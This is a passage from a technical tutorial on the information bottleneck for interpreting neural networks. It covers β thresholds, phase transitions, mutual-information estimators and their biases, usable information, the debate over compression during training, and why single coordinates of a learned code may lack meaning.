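The threshold is the upper limit of this ratio over all possible encoders, which is also the slope of the best curve at the origin. (Wu and colleagues put the weight on prediction, so the values of β below are the reciprocals of theirs.)

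In the two-bit example, the best encoders are copies of the first bit with some flip probability f. Let r = 1 − 2f, so that r is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for pure noise. Writing the entropy as a power series gives

I(X;Z) = (1/ln 2) · ( r²/2 + r⁴/12 + r⁶/30 + … ).

Y is the first bit, flipped with probability 0.1, so I(Z;Y) is the same series with (1 − 0.2)r = 0.8r in place of r. This multiplies the first term by 0.8² = 0.64 and the later terms by smaller factors, so the ratio is below 0.64 and approaches it as the copy gets noisier. The earlier point has a ratio of 0.173/0.278 = 0.62, which is just under this limit. An exact copy has a ratio of 0.53.

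For real data, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the threshold. For any group G of inputs, it is at least

[ Σ p(y|G)²/p(y) − 1 ] / [ 1/p(G) − 1 ],

where the sum runs over the values of Y. If G contains the inputs whose first bit is 1, the bound is (1.64 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.64, which is exact. In general the bound is high for a large group with a predictable target that is rare elsewhere. To find such a group, they train an ordinary classifier, sort the inputs by the predicted probability of each class, and search the sorted lists. If Y is a class drawn from the output probabilities of the network under study, those probabilities are already available and no extra classifier is necessary.

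Wu and colleagues tested the theory on images of the digits 0 and 1, after flipping a fifth of the labels. The formula gives a threshold of 0.36, but their VIB encoders learned nothing until β fell to about 0.31. Part of the gap may come from the encoder's limited capacity, which has the same effect as noisier data. Encoders with 128 units per hidden layer began to learn at a smaller β than those with 512. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 per cent label noise, the predicted and observed thresholds were both 0.954. With very noisy labels, the threshold can be as low as 0.002, and a sweep of β from 0.1 to 1 would produce only codes that carry no information. So it helps to check whether β was above the threshold before treating a collapsed encoder as a training failure.

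### Abrupt changes as β falls

Below the threshold, Z often gains distinctions one at a time. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (Wu and Fischer, 2020) derives when this happens. The rule uses the strongest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y, with the value of Z fixed. When β falls to the square of that correlation, a small change to the encoder can improve the objective, and Z begins to keep a new distinction. The Gaussian case, in which directions enter one after another, is the linear version of this rule.

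Suppose an image classifier recognises four equally common objects: collies, retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct object, 0.2 to the similar one and 0.05 to each of the other two, and Y is drawn from these probabilities. Y is in the correct pair 90 per cent of the time, so the best Z begins to distinguish dogs from pots when β falls below 0.64, the same threshold as for the first bit in the two-bit example. When Y is in the correct pair, it is the correct object seven times in nine, which gives a correlation of 5/9. The best Z therefore begins to distinguish the objects within each pair only when β falls below about 0.9 × (5/9)² = 0.28.

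These look like natural levels of description, and experiments partly confirm that real encoders go through them. Wu and Fischer gave four MNIST digits different rates of label noise and predicted three changes. The encoder learned the classes in order of increasing noise. The first two changes came close to the predicted values of β, but the encoder learned the noisiest class sooner than predicted. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, they predicted nine changes. Many matched visible jumps in the sweep over β, but the method seemed to miss some jumps at small β, possibly because VIB optimises bounds rather than the exact objective. They conjecture that the number of changes is at most one less than the number of classes.

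The levels depend on the target, though. In the MNIST experiment, the order came from noise the researchers added and had little to do with the shapes of the digits. If the classifier in the example confused collies with teapots rather than retrievers, the first level would group collies with teapots. When Y comes from the network's own output, an abrupt change therefore gives information about which inputs the network treats alike, but it isn't evidence that the network computes its answer in the same stages.

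### When the target is an exact function of X

Suppose Y is the classifier's most probable class instead of a draw from its probabilities. Y is then an exact function of X, and *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the ordinary sweep no longer works.

I(Z;Y) can't exceed I(X;Z) or H(Y). An encoder can reach these limits by copying Y into Z with probability α and leaving Z blank otherwise. Z then reveals Y a fraction α of the time, so I(Z;Y) = αH(Y). The encoder uses X only to compute Y, so I(X;Z) is also αH(Y). As α rises from 0 to 1, these codes trace a straight line from the origin to the corner where both quantities equal H(Y). No encoder can achieve a higher I(Z;Y) at the same I(X;Z), and the curve is flat beyond the corner.

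On the sloping line, the objective equals (1 − β) I(X;Z). For every β between 0 and 1, this is largest at the corner. At β = 1 it is the same at every point on the line, and above 1 it is largest when Z is constant. As β increases past 1, the optimal Z therefore switches from keeping all the information about Y to keeping none of it. This is why Chen and colleagues' estimates for MNIST clustered near the corner.

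The points in between have a further problem, which the four objects illustrate. Each code below has 1 bit of information about X.

| Z | I(Z;Y) in bits, Y the most probable class | I(Z;Y) in bits, Y drawn from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Dog or pot | 1 | 0.531 |
| Collie or teapot, against retriever or coffeepot | 1 | 0.189 |
| The exact object, but blank half the time | 1 | 0.372 |

If the target Y is the classifier's most probable class, all three codes are optimal for their size. The third still explains nothing, because it gives the classifier's full answer for half of the inputs and no information about the rest. If Y is instead sampled from the classifier's probabilities, the grouping into dogs and pots is clearly better than the other two.

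The same problem arises with human labels if each input has only one label. Using the full output probabilities avoids the problem only if Y is a sample from them. If Y is the list of probabilities itself, Y is again an exact function of X. The four objects have four different lists, so H(Y) is 2 bits and the curve is the same straight line. Training the decoder by cross-entropy against the output probabilities treats Y as a sample, since the loss averages over the possible values of Y. But sampling Y helps little when the network is very confident. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if Y is within ε of an exact function of X, every solution of the ordinary objective lies within a distance of order −ε log ε from the corner.

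Their remedy is to square the cost:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

On the sloping line, this objective equals r − βr², where r is I(X;Z). It is largest at r = 1/(2β), provided that value doesn't exceed H(Y), so each amount of information now has its own β. With the four objects, β = 0.25 selects 2 bits, 0.5 selects 1 bit and 1 selects half a bit. The value of β now depends on whether we measure information in bits or nats, and a β above 1 can still give a useful code.

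Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST with a two-dimensional Z. The ordinary objective gave only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed code with about 8 nats of information about the image, a compact cluster for each digit, and a single cluster for all digits. The collapse to a single cluster came at β ≈ 0.45, well below the theoretical value of 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. With the squared compression term, they found ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

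The three-cluster code gave the 1s and the 7s a cluster each and merged the other eight digits, while other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. If the digits are equally common, this code holds 0.64 nats and scores 0.43. Clusters of four, three and three digits would hold 1.09 nats and score 0.50, so training had not found the best code. Even perfect training wouldn't settle which digits belong together, because every grouping with the same cluster sizes would get the same score. The squared penalty allows codes with intermediate amounts of information, but finding a meaningful grouping requires another criterion or a target that distinguishes between groupings.

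*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) proves that any penalty that rises ever more steeply with I(X;Z) would work. One penalty it uses is exp(η(I(X;Z) − r\*)), where r\* is the amount of information the researcher wants and η is a large number. On the sloping line, the solution has I(X;Z) = r\* − ln(βη)/η. With η = 200, multiplying β by a thousand lowers I(X;Z) by only 0.035, so β hardly needs tuning. On MNIST, setting r\* to 2 bits gave approximately that amount at different values of β. A researcher can therefore sweep over r\* directly.

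### Why a noiseless encoder has infinite information

All of these objectives require I(X;Z) to be finite, but it is usually infinite for a noiseless encoder of continuous activations. If Z is a single number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, knowing which of 8 equal intervals contains it gives 3 bits of information about X, and each halving of the intervals adds another bit, without limit. Amjad and Geiger prove that I(X;Z) is infinite for standard noiseless networks even if only part of the distribution of X is continuous.

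If X has finitely many values, the information is finite but no more useful. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that for common activation functions it then doesn't depend on the weights. An encoder that gives 60,000 different images 60,000 different codes keeps log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits, whether it places similar images together or scatters them at random. Here too, changing β can't help choose between such encoders.

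Noise makes the information finite because it makes nearby codes hard to tell apart. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the number above, Z holds about 4.6 bits of information about X. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it holds about 7.9 bits. Spreading the codes ten times further apart has the same effect as reducing the noise tenfold, so a value in bits means little without the noise level and the scale of the codes.

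Noise limits what the decoder can use only if it is present while the encoder runs. The decoder then has to predict Y from the noisy code and can't rely on differences that the noise hides. If the researcher adds noise or sorts activations into bins only when measuring, the network can still use those differences. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) therefore requires the noise to be part of the network's operation. Measurements by binning can also depend on the activation function. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi compared networks with five activation functions and found that I(X;Z), measured by binning, fell during training only for tanh.

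### Choosing the dimension and the codebook size

The number of dimensions in a continuous Z doesn't limit how much information it can hold, since one number with little noise can hold many bits. But too few dimensions can force the encoder to drop information it would otherwise keep. In the earlier Gaussian illustration, Z needs two dimensions at β = 0.4 and four at β = 0.05. It is sensible to start with more dimensions than seem necessary and check that doubling the number doesn't change the curve.

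A codebook with K entries limits I(X;Z) to at most log₂ K bits. If the encoder always gives the same input the same entry, I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z, which is lower than log₂ K when some entries are rare or unused. For the four objects, with Y drawn from the output probabilities, the best codebooks give the following values.

| Entries | I(X;Z), in bits | I(Z;Y), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
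| 2 | 1 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.637 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.743 |

The first bit adds 0.531 bits of predictive information and the second only 0.212, so the curve bends at two entries. A fifth entry would add nothing. Wu and Fischer mention a method by Strouse and Schwab that chooses the number of clusters from the angle of such a bend. If Y were the most probable class, each bit would add a full bit of predictive information and there would be no bend before the fourth entry.

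### Running the sweep

1. Train a predictor of Y from X without compression. Its held-out cross-entropy shows how much predictive information one can expect to keep, and its forecasts give an estimate of the threshold.
2. Choose values of β spaced by a constant factor, from just above the threshold down to where prediction stops improving. For a target that is an exact function of X, use the squared cost or a series of values for r\*.
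3. At each value, train about five encoders from different random seeds. Start each one afresh, because an encoder that continues from the previous β may stay in its old solution.
4. Plot every run on the information plane using held-out data, including the runs that collapsed. The highest points approximate the best curve, apart from errors in estimating the information, and the spread below them shows how much depends on training.
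5. Look for a bend, using ordinary rather than logarithmic axes, since a logarithmic axis can create one. Train more encoders around it and check whether different seeds merge the same inputs.
6. Report the whole curve and the spread between seeds, along with whichever encoder is chosen for closer study.

Twelve values of β with five seeds each require 60 training runs. This is usually practical for a small encoder on saved activations, but not when each run trains a large network. *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (2024) reduces the number of runs by training one model for all values of β at once, and Murphy and Bassett raised β gradually within a single run. Either approach is worth repeating with other seeds. For circuits, Bian and colleagues compared performance at many circuit sizes, which is similar to a sweep.

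Some curves have no bend. In the two-bit example, the slope falls smoothly from 0.64 to zero, so any single choice of β would be arbitrary. In such cases, it is better to describe Z at several levels of compression, as Murphy and Bassett did for the bicycle rentals.

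## Measuring how much information the variable keeps

In a toy example we can calculate I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) from known probabilities, but for real activations we have only samples, so every point on the information plane is an estimate. Each common estimation method tends to err in a particular direction.

| Method | Usually applied to | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's loss on held-out data | I(Z;Y) | Too low |
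| Rate, the KL term in the VIB loss | I(X;Z) | Too high |
| Contrastive estimate from a batch of N | I(X;Z) | Too low, and never above log N |
| Counting pairs of discrete codes | Either | Too high in small samples |
| Difference between two cross-entropies | I(Z;Y) when H(Y) is unknown | Either direction |

### Estimates from the encoder and decoder

As in the VIB loss, the entropy of the target minus the decoder's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y). With a finite sample, this bound holds only on held-out data, and only up to sampling error. A decoder that has memorised the training targets can have almost no training loss even when Z doesn't help predict the targets of new inputs.

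The bound can also be loose because the decoder is overconfident. In the two-bit example, if Z is the first bit, I(Z;Y) is 0.531 bits. A decoder that gives a probability of 90 per cent to the value matching Z recovers this amount exactly. At 99 per cent the estimate falls to 0.323 bits, and at 99.9 per cent to 0.002 bits, although all three decoders are right 90 per cent of the time. It is therefore worth correcting the decoder's confidence on a separate set of inputs before concluding that Z lost information.

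When Y is a class label, we can calculate H(Y) from the class frequencies. When Y is a later internal state or a passage of text, H(Y) is unknown, but we can estimate it with the cross-entropy of a second predictor that doesn't receive Z. This cross-entropy and that of the predictor that receives Z are both too high, so the difference between them may overestimate or underestimate the information Z keeps about Y.

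The rate, an upper bound on I(X;Z), was 2.08 bits in the earlier example with two inputs, although Z held only 0.99. If the encoder adds Gaussian noise of the same variance v to every point it computes, there is another upper bound that needs only the covariance matrix C of those points. Tran gives it as

½ ln det(I + C/v).

In the two-input example, C is 2.25 and v is 0.25, so the bound is ½ ln 10 = 1.15 nats, or 1.66 bits. This bound is closer because it in effect uses the best Gaussian of any variance as the reference.

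When we plot the decoder's estimate against the rate, the point therefore lies below and to the right of the encoder's true position. A point close to the best possible curve is good evidence that the encoder is efficient, but a point far from it may reflect either a poor encoder or loose bounds.

### Why samples cannot certify large amounts of information

A contrastive estimate measures how well a model can match each code to the input that produced it. Take a batch of N inputs with their codes, and train a function s(x,z) to give high scores to true pairs. The estimate is the average over the batch of

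ln [ exp s(xᵢ,zᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp s(xⱼ,zᵢ) ) ].

The numerator is also one of the N terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed ln N, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024 inputs. Xu and colleagues cite this ceiling as a source of large bias. The estimate that Kolchinsky and colleagues calculate from distances between codes has the same ceiling, because each code is at distance zero from itself. The ImageNet encoder has a rate of about 45 bits, so confirming that Z holds that much information would take a batch of 2⁴⁵ inputs, or about 35 trillion.

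A cleverer estimator can't remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a bound will be no higher than

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96 per cent. With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. With a million it is 47 bits, which would only just allow for the 45 bits of the ImageNet encoder. Certifying 300 bits would take about 10⁴⁴ samples.

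The reason is that a sample contains very little evidence about how many values it has missed. Suppose all N inputs in a sample are different. There may be infinitely many possible inputs, or there may be only 50N² equally common ones, since N draws from those would still almost always be different. If there are 50N², the entropy of X is only ln(50N²) ≈ 2 ln N + 3.9 nats, and I(X;Z) can't exceed it. A method that certified more than this from the sample would then be wrong.

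McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published guarantee for MINE, a popular estimator that trains a neural network f to maximise

E[f] over true pairs − ln E[exp f] over shuffled pairs.

A few rare pairs with very large values of f can dominate the second average, and if the sample contains none of them, the estimate comes out too high. A moderate number of samples may therefore not be enough for an accurate estimate, contrary to the guarantee. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes more generally that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the amount of information one wants to certify.

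These limits matter much less for I(Z;Y) when Y is a label, because a label with ten classes, for example, has at most 3.3 bits of entropy. They also don't affect upper bounds such as the rate. When the amount of information is large, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating it as the difference between two cross-entropies. This estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound, but in their experiments on synthetic data it was more accurate than the existing lower-bound estimators.

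### Counting discrete codes

If the encoder outputs an entry from a codebook, we can estimate information by counting how often each pair of values occurs and putting the frequencies into Shannon's formula. This requires no extra network, but it has a bias of its own. Even if two codes are independent, some pairs will occur slightly more often than expected in a finite sample, and the formula treats every such deviation as dependence. For independent codes with K and L possible values, the average spurious information is roughly

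(K − 1)(L − 1) / 2N nats.

Suppose we estimate how much information a code from a codebook of 256 entries has about a code from a codebook of 64, and most pairs can occur. With N samples, the spurious information is about 255 × 63 / (2N) nats. This is 0.80 nats for 10,000 samples, nearly a fifth of the 4.16 nats that the smaller codebook can hold, and 0.008 nats for a million. The formula is only approximate at 10,000 samples because there are 16,384 possible pairs. If all entries are equally common, a more exact calculation gives about 0.85 nats. Dividing the estimate by the entropy of one of the codes, to get a score between 0 and 1, does not remove the bias.

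A shuffled-pairs check measures this bias. Randomly changing which code in the first list goes with which code in the second breaks any real connection between the lists, so any information measured after the shuffle is spurious. Repeating the shuffle a hundred times gives an average and a spread to compare with the original value. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so when the samples are tokens, it is safer to swap whole documents of similar length than single tokens.

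Collecting more data until the shuffled value is negligible is better than subtracting the shuffled average from the original estimate, which can overcorrect. For example, if the first code completely determines the second, only 256 pairs ever occur and counting produces almost no spurious information, but the shuffled value would still be about 0.8 nats at 10,000 samples.

The same check works for a decoder. After training on shuffled targets, it should predict held-out targets no better than a constant forecast. If it does better, the training and test data may overlap, or the scoring may contain a mistake.

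### Information that a limited predictor can use

Usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of predictors can extract, avoids many of these difficulties. Xu and colleagues define it as follows. Let H_V(Y|Z) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that a member of V can reach when it receives Z, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without Z. The usable information is

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

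For each forecast its members can make, V must also contain a predictor that gives that forecast for every value of Z. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition gives ordinary mutual information. If V consists of linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it gives the variance of Y that a linear regression explains. Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. If Y is a scrambled version of Z that is easy to compute but hard to undo, I_V(Z→Y) is high and I_V(Y→Z) is low.

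Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of all forecast probabilities lie between −B and B, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. With B = 5 nats and a million samples, there is a 90 per cent probability that the error is at most 0.025 nats plus a term that grows with the complexity of V. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's result because bounded log-probabilities also limit how large the usable information can be.

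A small network shows how usable information can rise from layer to layer while Shannon information can't. Let the input be two independent fair bits, a and b, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1),

and its output is h₁ − 2h₂, which equals Y. V is the family of logistic regressions.

| Layer | Information about the input, in bits | Information about Y, in bits | Usable information about Y, in bits |
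|---|---|---|---|
| Input bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden units | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A logistic regression on the input bits can do no better than 50/50, because neither bit alone carries information about Y and the model can only add their effects. The hidden units take the same values for the inputs 01 and 10. This loses half a bit of information about the input but makes Y a weighted sum of the two units, which a logistic regression can use.

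The choice of V for a compressed variable Z should depend on the claim being made. If the claim is that a person could read the target off Z, V can be a family of simple predictors, such as linear models or short lists of rules. If the claim is that Z has lost information, V should be as powerful as possible, since *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information even when little of it is usable.

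### Measuring how easily a predictor learns

Two codes can have the same usable information even though one takes far more data to learn from. The description length that Voita and Titov use for probes includes this difference. One of their two ways of calculating it, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to describe the labels. It also tends to remove unnecessary units from the probe during training, so the size of the remaining network also indicates how complicated the relationship between the probe's inputs and the labels is.

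The online code has no separate charge for the weights. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the codes Z, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of labels at full cost, log₂ C bits each for C classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its forecasts to shorten the second block. They retrain on the first two blocks, transmit the third, and so on. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_n, the total length given in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) is

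t₁ log₂ C − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their codes),

where θᵢ are the weights of the probe after training on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels from two classes, in blocks ending at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits. With one code, the probe learns quickly, and labels in the next three blocks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits each, for a total of 290 bits. With another code, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits each, for a total of 430 bits. The final loss is the same, but the target is harder to learn from the second code.

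According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Blier and Ollivier found that variational codes were often much longer than necessary and that online codes followed generalisation more closely. Both code lengths depend on the number of labels, because the extra bits needed for learning are spread over all of them. Comparing layers or values of β therefore requires the same labels, blocks and probe.

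### The dispute over compression during training

The result of one well-known experiment depended on the choice of estimator. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that small networks train in two phases. The layers first gained information about both the input and the label, then lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that the second phase helps explain why deep networks generalise. If they were right, ordinary training would produce something like a bottleneck variable without a separate encoder.

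They measured information by dividing each activation's range into bins and counting. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with different activation functions. According to Westphal and colleagues, networks with tanh activations compressed, while networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, did not. The ReLU networks still generalised well.

A single unit shows how this can happen. Suppose the input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activation is tanh(wx), and there are ten bins of width 0.2. When the weight w is 1, the activations spread over eight bins and the binned information is 2.98 bits. If training raises w to 20, most activations are close to −1 or 1, and the binned information falls to 1.41 bits, which looks like compression. But tanh is one-to-one, so x can still be recovered exactly from the activation. With ReLU and the same bin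 width, the same increase in w raises the binned information from 1.77 to 4.28 bits, because ReLU has no upper limit and larger weights spread the activations over more bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues then raised a more general objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. In a noiseless network, the true I(X;Z) is typically constant or infinite, so a fall in the measured value can't be a fall in mutual information. It can, however, show that activations have moved closer together relative to the bin width.

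Some studies do find that networks compress. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) mentions one that found compression even with ReLU when the input contained information irrelevant to the task. Another study, which used a kernel-based estimator, found both phases in a larger image classifier. Its estimates obeyed the data-processing inequality in all but one layer, where the violation shows that the estimator made an error. Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure, based on how much the input features predict together beyond what they predict separately. This measure shows compression with all five activation functions they tested, but it doesn't settle whether I(X;Z) falls, because it is a different quantity and they still estimate it by binning.

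### Compression in language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to large language models. Ordinary binning takes too much memory for these models, so the paper uses a different estimator, which works as follows.

1. Scale every activation vector to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions for each layer.
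3. Assign each vector partly to every reference direction, with larger shares for the closer ones. A temperature setting, adjusted for the number of dimensions, determines how sharp the assignment is.
4. Average the shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution. Divide by ln 100, so that the maximum is 1, and average over layers.
5. Repeat the calculation for each input token separately. The overall entropy minus the average of these entropies is the estimate of I(X;Z).

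Replacing the input token with the following token gives I(Z;Y). Conklin and colleagues also did both calculations with sequences of two, three and four tokens. They used 10,000 samples of web text and checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo2, an open family of language models. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, both quantities rose at first. I(X;Z) then fell, and the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) moved towards 1, which they interpret as approaching the best possible compression. In the 1-billion-parameter model, both quantities also rose at first, but the model then drifted slowly away from the best possible compression.

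They then compared 47 finished models from six families. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and average performance on six benchmarks.

| Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| I(X;Z), for single tokens | −0.38 |
| I(Z;Y), for single tokens | 0.08 |
| I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two responses people preferred | 0.76 |

The ratio did not predict how well models follow instructions (correlation 0.07), but preference information did (0.39). Conklin and colleagues note that the preferred responses were often also more correct, which may explain part of the last row. Models in one family share much of their data and training methods, so there are effectively fewer than 47 independent cases.

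The estimator avoids the simplest form of the tanh problem, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction. It also gives finite values, and the two-phase pattern persisted with 50 reference directions and with other text. But the blurring still happens only during measurement. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts lead to different activations holds throughout training, so the true information about the prompt doesn't fall in these models either. Conklin and colleagues measured how widely the directions spread at one level of sharpness. They say they do not estimate the true entropy, only a value useful for comparisons on the same data.

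The claim that the compression is nearly optimal has weaker support. The researchers could not calculate the best possible curve for the full vocabularies, so they used the diagonal where I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z). They acknowledge that the true curve is generally lower. For single tokens, even the diagonal isn't an upper limit, because X is only the current token while Z also depends on earlier ones. For example, if Z stored only the previous token, and that token helped predict the next one but was independent of the current one, I(X;Z) would be zero and I(Z;Y) would be positive.

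Longer sequences repeat less often in the data, which biases the ratio towards 1. If every sequence occurred only once, each separate entropy in step 5 would come from a single vector. The average would then be the same for input and output sequences, and the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model, trained or not. Conklin and colleagues find that models get closer to the diagonal as sequences get longer, but this bias would produce the same trend. They consider the estimates reliable up to three tokens and noisy at four. Shuffling the sequence labels would show how much of the trend comes from the bias.

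Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, compare models that read text in both directions with models that read only from left to right. Their method, FlowNIB, uses MINE and scales the estimates by the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. It maximises

α I(X;Z) + (1 − α) I(Z;Y),

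with α falling during training. They report higher information in the bidirectional models and a fitting phase followed by compression. This does not answer the earlier objections. The schedule first rewards information about the input and then stops rewarding it, so it encourages the two phases, and their definition of a valid information plane requires those phases in advance. The scaling adds another difficulty, since an estimate can fall simply because the activations spread over more directions.

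Spiridonov and colleagues measure how much of a layer's input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, as the share of variance recovered on held-out images. They treat this as usable information and make no claim about Shannon information. Excluding layers that process one position at a time, the share fell from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven of nine image classifiers. The best predictor of the share was the number of directions the input varied in, relative to the layer's width.

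Because of the dispute over compression, Spiridonov and colleagues also compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape. Averaged over layers, the decoder recovered less from the trained version in 10 of 13 networks. The differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and three of the ten negative ones were smaller than 0.01 in size, which they consider too small to separate from the effect of the decoder. So training sometimes makes a layer's input harder to recover, but it does not generally compress the input in the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described.

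Tests against exact values show how well recovered variance tracks information. On tiny black-and-white image patches with added noise, its rank correlation with true information was 0.97 for the best possible decoder and 0.85 for a linear one. In comparisons between task-trained and random encoders, the linear decoder recovered more variance from the encoder with more information in only 68 per cent of pairs. Recovered variance gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, whereas mutual information also counts small variations that stand out from the noise. In one layer, with the inputs modelled as Gaussian, the trained filters held 206 bits and random filters 261. In two later layers, the trained filters also held less information than random ones, yet allowed a better reconstruction at low noise.

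## Working out what the variable stands for

We can measure that Z holds 3 bits of information about the target without knowing what those bits describe. One way to find out is to sort the inputs by each coordinate of Z in turn and look for what changes. This works only if each coordinate corresponds to a single property of the input, which the bottleneck's objective doesn't require.

### Why a single coordinate may mean nothing

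Suppose a network reads descriptions of flats and predicts their rent and the travel time to the city centre. An encoder compresses one of its layers to two coordinates, the flat's size and its distance from the centre, both in standard deviations from the average. Now rotate all the codes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

(size + distance)/√2 and (distance − size)/√2.

The rotation moves a flat that is one standard deviation above average on both original coordinates from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0). Sorting the flats by the first new coordinate would put large, remote ones at one end and small, central ones at the other, and it would be hard to say what that coordinate stands for. But the rotation loses no information, because the decoder can recover the size by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and dividing by √2. Both information terms stay the same, as they do under any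 one-to-one relabelling of Z, so the exact objective gives both versions of Z the same score.

The Gaussian reference in the VIB loss doesn't settle the axes either, because it fixes the centre and scale of the codes but not their orientation. But most encoders add independent noise to each coordinate, and this restriction can favour certain axes. Suppose the decoder needs the size precisely and the distance only roughly, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the size and 0.8 on the distance. After the rotation, the same noise would be correlated between the two coordinates, which such an encoder can't produce. To keep the size equally precise along the rotated axes, it would have to lower the noise to 0.2 on both, which adds 1.09 nats to the rate. Training would therefore favour the original axes. If the two quantities needed the same precision, though, every rotation would be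 equally good.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result for models that learn from the inputs alone, such as variational autoencoders. For any Z with two or more independent continuous coordinates, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(Z) has the same distribution as Z, but changing any one coordinate of Z changes every coordinate of f(Z). For Gaussian coordinates, f can be a rotation. For uniform ones, we can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. X alone doesn't determine whether Z or f(Z) generated the data, so a model that learns only from X could match either. If its coordinates match those of one, they are mixtures of the other's.

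A bottleneck has a target Y, but the target only partly helps us work out what the variable Z stands for. A flexible decoder can undo an invertible function f before making its prediction, so Z and f(Z) predict Y equally well. The target would distinguish between them only if the decoder were limited in how it could use each coordinate.

### Assumptions that fix the axes

Locatello and colleagues also tested how much the theorem matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods designed to separate the factors behind an image with six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven datasets. The seed and the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. For most methods, stronger regularisation made the sampled codes less correlated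 across coordinates but made the encoder's means more correlated. Researchers usually interpret the means, which may be dependent even when the sampled codes closely match a reference with independent coordinates.

The theorem implies that separated coordinates are possible only with some further assumption. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists explicit supervision, implicit supervision and built-in preferences of the model as possible sources of such assumptions, and adds that real data may have structure that leads some models to the separated solution. Independent component analysis is the classical example of a method with a sufficient assumption. It can recover the sources if X is a linear mixture of independent sources that aren't Gaussian. No such general result exists for nonlinear mixtures. Other methods rely on known relations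 between examples, such as consecutive frames of a video.

It is therefore worth training several encoders from different seeds before naming a coordinate, because a name for one that doesn't recur describes only a single training run. If the coordinate does recur, something in the data or the encoder has fixed the axes, though they may not match any human concept.

A codebook avoids the rotation problem because the only way to relabel it is to renumber its entries, which leaves the groups of inputs unchanged. Someone still has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not attempt this for their codes.

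### Comparing the variable with human categories

The least restrictive way to interpret Z is to train it without human concepts and compare it with them afterwards. Li and Eisner (2019) did this for grammar in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*. X was ELMo's vector for a word in its sentence, and Y was the sentence's dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation. They trained encoders for nine languages, with Z either a vector or one of 64 discrete tags. They gave the encoders no part-of-speech labels, so any match between Z and parts of speech had to arise because parts of speech are useful for parsing.

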